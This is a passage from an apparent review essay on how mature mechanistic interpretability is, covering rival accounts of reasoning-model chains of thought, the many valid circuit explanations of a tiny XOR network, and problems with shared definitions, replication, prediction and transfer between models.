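| Suppress conversational markers | Predicts fewer corrections† | Silent† | Silent† | Predicts little change† | Predicts lower accuracy |

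Only seven of the 25 entries come from supporters, which is perhaps a better sign of interpretability's immaturity than the number of views. Supporters could also reject some of the inferences. For example, someone who holds the dual-process view might say that slow thinking can take place in hidden states, in which case the view would imply nothing about filler.

Several of the differences are harmless. The dual-process and scratchpad views imply much the same results in the first four experiments, so a researcher can hold both. Both the dual-process and society views imply that a model will do worse without its "Wait"s. To distinguish these two views, an experimenter would have to suppress the conversational style while leaving the checking intact.

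The rationalisation and scratchpad views do conflict, most clearly over long problems, because the steps can't have produced an answer that was fixed before them. The probe experiments have partly settled this for open models by showing that the answer isn't always fixed before the text is written, but that the model doesn't always need the text. The argument's second premise is therefore too pessimistic, since researchers have ruled out strong versions of some views, although the weaker versions survive.

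The retrieval version of the illusion view survives more because it is vague than because the experiments were poor. It makes no prediction about four of the five experiments, and no experiment can rule out a view that is compatible with every result. The original claim about a limit on complexity was easier to disprove, and later results have weakened it.

### Many explanations that pass the same tests

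Better experiments might still leave more than one plausible explanation. Méloux and colleagues tested this on a network small enough for them to check a very large number of candidates. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

There are several ways to build XOR out of simpler operations. One is "A or B, but not both A and B". Another is "A without B, or B without A". A mechanistic explanation has to say which procedure the network follows and which neurons carry it out. Researchers look for such explanations in two ways:

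- **Circuit first:** They find a part of the network, called a circuit, that gives the right outputs by itself. Then they work out which logical operation each neuron in it performs.
- **Algorithm first:** They choose a procedure and look for neurons that match its intermediate steps. To test a match, they change those neurons and check that the output changes as the procedure says it should.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. Each had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. When they started from algorithms instead, they tested only two and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Most of these explanations were incompatible, because they attributed different algorithms to the network or located the same algorithm in different neurons.

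As the researchers widened the networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the other method. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation. The researchers also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

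All these networks are tiny compared with a language model, and nobody can list the possible explanations of R1 in this way. Méloux and colleagues reply that if the problem goes away in large models, somebody has to show why. Still, their tests are easier to pass than they sound, because a circuit can give the right outputs by itself even if the full network doesn't depend on it. In their November review, Barez and colleagues recommend also checking that removing the circuit impairs the behaviour but leaves unrelated behaviour intact.

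New inputs can also help. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that translates English into Spanish and was trained on sentences in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One neuron is active whenever the model chooses the masculine article "el". It might detect doctors, which would make the model biased, or it might detect men. Sentences like those in the training data can't distinguish the two, but a sentence about a man with a different job could. XOR has only four basic inputs, so Méloux and colleagues' network allowed few such tests. Language models allow a great many, which is a reason to hope that the problem is less severe for them.

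Méloux and colleagues accept that people who only want to predict or control a model can manage with several explanations, as long as each one works. Having several explanations matters more to anyone who wants to know whether a chain of thought is a true account of what happened, because they have to assume there is one true account to compare it with.

### Judging the field directly

One can judge how mature interpretability is by whether it has shared definitions, experiments that separate one hypothesis from another, results that others can replicate, predictions made in advance, and findings that transfer between models.

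Researchers still don't share definitions of basic terms. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) found four uses of the word "mechanistic". The narrowest requires a claim about causes, and a broader one covers any study of a model's internals. The other two refer to groups of researchers rather than methods. "Feature" is ambiguous too. According to Williams and colleagues, some researchers use it for a part of the network, such as a direction in its hidden states, and others use it for something in the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge.

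The field has made progress, however. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives a definition of mechanistic explanation that others could adopt. It requires an explanation to be about the model itself, refer to things that really exist in it, trace causes step by step, and lead to testable predictions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) recommends replacing questions such as "Is this the honesty feature?" with questions about a precisely stated causal quantity. Distinguishing monitorability from faithfulness has been just as useful in work on chains of thought.

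Researchers have also become better at designing experiments that distinguish between hypotheses, such as Zaman and Srivastava's mediation analysis, Bogdan and colleagues' resampling and Wang's six conditions. But they have not agreed on how to score the results. The November review by Barez and colleagues reports that different methods use incompatible measures, and that papers often present selected examples and leave out simple baselines. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the lack of a general way to evaluate explanations has limited progress.

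Shared benchmarks now exist for some methods, but the review's plan to judge every method on the same five qualities, including stability and whether people can use the explanations, is still only a proposal. Olah and Jermyn would advise against settling on standard measures too early. In some of their team's work, summary statistics made a new technique look promising until the researchers inspected the features it had found. The hint test has a similar problem, because its scores depend heavily on the method of judging. A standard measure is an improvement only once researchers know that it tracks the property they care about.

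The strongest evidence that interpretability is immature comes from replication. Anyone can rerun an experiment on a neural network with the same code, but it is much harder to reach the same conclusion through a slightly different, equally reasonable analysis. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested this for circuits, following a plan published in advance. When defensible details of the analysis varied, the evidence had a "flip rate" of about 73%. The choice of metric mattered most, but holding it constant lowered the rate by only about 14 percentage points. One of seven published options for finding circuits didn't run on the software library's own standard task.

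Sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness. When researchers retrain one from a different random starting point, often fewer than half of its features stay the same, according to the November review, although broader groups of features are more stable. This is especially concerning for the society view, because Kim and colleagues' best-known causal test steered a single feature from one sparse autoencoder.

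Behavioural results on reasoning models have held up better. Several teams have repeated the hint test and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and found the same broad pattern, though their numbers differ. In the study of circuits, one disagreement led to a better theory within about two years. In 2023 and 2024, two teams published conflicting explanations of how small networks learn operations from group theory, a branch of algebra. In 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete and gave a broader account that included them. However, the networks were small and the task had an exact mathematical description.

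On predictions, Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on Kuhn's distinction between an explanation's accuracy and its fruitfulness:

$$\text{accuracy} = P(x_T \mid E), \qquad \text{fruitfulness} = P(x_I \mid E)$$

$E$ is the explanation, $x_T$ is the data researchers had when they proposed it, and $x_I$ is data they got later. Most evidence for the five views concerns accuracy, because supporters explain texts that models have already written. The scratchpad view has the best record on fruitfulness, because later experiments with filler tokens are consistent with its theory. The dual-process view also correctly predicted the direction of both effects in the shopping experiment by Halimeh and colleagues.

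Researchers can also make predictions about a network's insides. *Zoom In* argues that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens if its weights change. Researchers can now locate some facts in a language model and edit them, although the early methods damaged the model's other abilities. Steering is less predictable, and often works worse on tasks that differ from the ones used to develop it.

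Interpretability findings and methods transfer unevenly between models. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four different image networks, but called their evidence anecdotal. Researchers have since adapted several methods from transformers to other kinds of network, with mixed success. Some findings don't transfer within a single model. Lee and colleagues describe a feature linked to refusing requests that researchers had found using chat conversations, but that didn't carry over to ordinary web text.

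*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes that laboratories state their claims in a common format that software can check, and count a claim as confirmed only if it also holds on unfamiliar kinds of input. For reasoning models, the harder test would be whether findings about R1 and other open models also hold for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.
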